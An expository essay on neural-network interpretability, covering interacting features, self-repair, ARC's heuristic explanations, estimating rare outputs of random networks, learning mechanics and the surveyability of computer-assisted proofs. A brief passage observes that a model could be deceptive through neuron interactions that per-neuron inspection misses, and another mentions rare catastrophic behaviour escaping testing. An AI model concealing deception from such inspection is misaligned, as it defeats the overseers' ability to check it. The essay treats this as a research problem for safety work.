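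Telephone engineers have found that services that are easy to explain separately can interact in ways those explanations don't cover. Call waiting alerts someone who is on the phone to a second call. Call forwarding can send a call elsewhere if the line is busy. Neither explanation settles what should happen when a customer has both services and a second call comes in.

Suppose 1,000 people divide up the 30 million features that Anthropic found in one model, so that each studies 30,000. For only about one in 1,000 pairs of features would the same person study both. Most pairs probably don't interact, but nobody can tell which ones do by studying only their own share.

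Self-repair makes it harder to combine findings from different researchers. Suppose a network has two units, either of which can produce the right answer on its own. Two researchers each delete a different unit and see no change. Both correctly report that the network works without the unit they deleted, but anyone who relies on these reports to delete both units will break it.

One of ARC's researchers makes a similar point about deception. No single neuron can be deceptive, so someone who examined a model one neuron at a time would find no deception, even if interactions between its neurons made it deceptive. On this view, the parts of a good explanation must be simple and must not be able to work together in ways the explanation misses.

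In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician asks whether every kind of input could have its own explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. For instance, a unit might mark closing brackets in computer code and punchlines in jokes. A team studying code and a team studying jokes could each explain the unit correctly for their own texts, but neither could predict what the model would do with a joke written in code.

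### Explanations that a machine holds

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 units in the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts that activated a unit and wrote a short label. It then used only the label to guess the unit's activations on other texts, and the researchers scored the label by how well the guesses matched the real activations. Most labels scored poorly, though just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. A person can read any one of these labels but would need a machine to search and combine them all.

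AI systems have also begun to do research. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models. The agents' best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. In alignment research like this, a test can show whether a method works, but an explanation is harder to check. If a machine produces an explanation that no person can read, we need some way to tell whether it explains anything.

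ARC proposes that an explanation should let us estimate what a computation will do without running it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the rule behind these estimates. If we know how likely each of two things is but nothing about how they are related, we treat them as independent until someone points out a connection.

The main example is about prime numbers. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If a number being prime had no bearing on whether the number two higher is prime, about one number in 85 would start a pair of primes two apart, so we would expect roughly one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. (There are actually four, which is a lot for so short a range.) The same reasoning gives the same estimate for primes one apart, until someone points out that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so there can't be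 any in this range. For primes two apart, accounting for the known connections between whether one number is prime and whether the other is raises the estimate by about 30%.

We can reason about a network in the same way. Take the XOR network, and suppose that each input is on half the time.

1. The first hidden unit counts the ones, so its average is ½ + ½ = 1.

2. The second comes on only when both inputs are on. We know nothing about how the inputs are related, so we presume that they are independent and estimate that this happens ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time.

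3. The output is the first unit minus twice the second, so its average is 1 − 2 × ¼ = ½.

4. Now someone points out that the two inputs always match. The second unit must then be on half the time, and the estimate becomes 1 − 2 × ½ = 0.

Each estimate is right for what we knew at the time, and we got both without running any input through the network.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for larger networks with random weights. They calculate the average of each activation, how much it varies and how pairs of activations vary together, and carry these figures through the network one layer at a time. The most detailed versions of the method also track groups of three or four activations.

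In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best methods had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than testing random inputs with the same amount of computation. They did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 tests, one method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many tests would usually not turn up a single case. This could matter for safety, because a disastrous behaviour may be too rare to appear in testing. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the methods did worse than testing.

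Random weights are also the easy case. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so estimates that assume independence can be badly wrong unless they include information about those dependencies. ARC calls this information "advice" and hopes that a search like gradient descent can find it. One of its researchers says they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

Researchers can judge whether an explanation is complete without asking whether a person finds it enlightening. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes adding up the coincidences within an explanation and whatever it leaves surprising. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, the explanation relies on about 40 bits of facts about the weights, such as whether each is positive or negative. Training plausibly had to get about that much right, so ARC considers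 the network fully understood.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says he thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks it more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than finding the behaviour, which for a network means training it. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%.

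Even if ARC's approach succeeded, people would get a number, perhaps an estimate of how often a model would cause a catastrophe, rather than an explanation they could read. They would have to trust the method that produced it. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

### Explaining the training instead

The finished weights may also be the wrong place to look for an explanation. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

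Lillicrap and Kording advise studying how networks learn, which would explain the training rather than the trained network. But a short recipe for training a network to play Go isn't enough, because a useful theory would have to predict what training produces without running the training again.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They want it to predict broad statistics rather than every weight, because a theory as detailed as the network itself would be of little use.

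One of their examples starts from a simple calculation. If a parameter's loss is shaped like a parabola, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the lowest point by

1 − step size × curvature

For the weight we trained in the XOR network, the step size was 0.1 and the curvature was 2, so the factor was 0.8 and each step covered a fifth of the remaining distance to the minimum. With a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but still ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step ends up further away. Steps start to move further away when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size, which is 20 here. In experiments with real networks, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction rises during training until it reaches this limit, then stays near it.

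A short formula can predict something about networks with a vast number of parameters, but it doesn't describe what any of those networks has learned. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they accept that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They also expect that building up to large language models will take considerable time.

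What a network learns depends heavily on its data. According to Simon and colleagues, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. This suggests that an explanation based on the data could cover many networks. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment depends on understanding how patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure. They note that two networks can do equally well on their training data and still behave differently on new inputs.

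Explaining the training also falls short when we want to understand a particular network. Zhao and colleagues' addition networks differed only in their random seeds, yet some could add longer numbers and others mostly couldn't. A theory of training might predict how many would succeed without identifying which ones. Similarly, epidemiologists can explain why smoking causes lung cancer without knowing whether a particular smoker has it.

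### Can an explanation be too long to survey?

Mathematicians have argued about a similar question since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. According to this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a shared border always differ. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions.

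2. Any such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of nearly 2,000.

3. If a map that needs five colours contains one of these arrangements, we can turn it into a map with fewer regions that also needs five. This contradicts the first step, so no map needs five colours.

A computer checked the third step for every arrangement, which took more than 1,000 hours. Other mathematicians later cut the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof-checking program had verified in full. But nobody has worked through all the cases by hand.

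The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. Nobody can do that with the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, so he concluded that people know the theorem partly by experiment. Paul Teller replied that people survey a proof to check it, and that an argument can be a proof even if nobody can survey it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that a calculation by hand also rests on an assumption about the world, because it assumes that the person doing it made no mistakes.

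Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, generalised the idea in his work on computer simulation. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for justifying its results. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A large network is opaque to everyone today, but whether it is essentially opaque depends on which elements matter. No human will ever know them all if they include every multiplication, but someone might if a few effective variables are enough.

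Humphreys thinks science now relies so much on opaque processes that philosophers can no longer treat human abilities as the measure of knowledge. Large collaborations raise a similar problem. In 1985 John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Yet it would be odd to deny that physicists knew the result.

However, knowing a result is different from understanding it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can trust an opaque simulation if its methods are reliable, but a reliable thermometer doesn't explain why a room is hot. On Wilkenfeld's account, understanding requires a process in a human mind, so an explanation that only a machine can use gives people no understanding. Someone who thinks an explanation consists of facts about a network's mechanism could still call this an explanation that nobody has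 understood.

The four-colour proof is easier to accept than a machine's explanation of a network would be, because people understand the proof's strategy and can check any case they choose. The proof also shows that any counterexample would have to contain something on its list of cases. Nobody has shown that everything a network does must involve something in a catalogue of its features. Compact proofs cover every possible input, but so far only for small networks.
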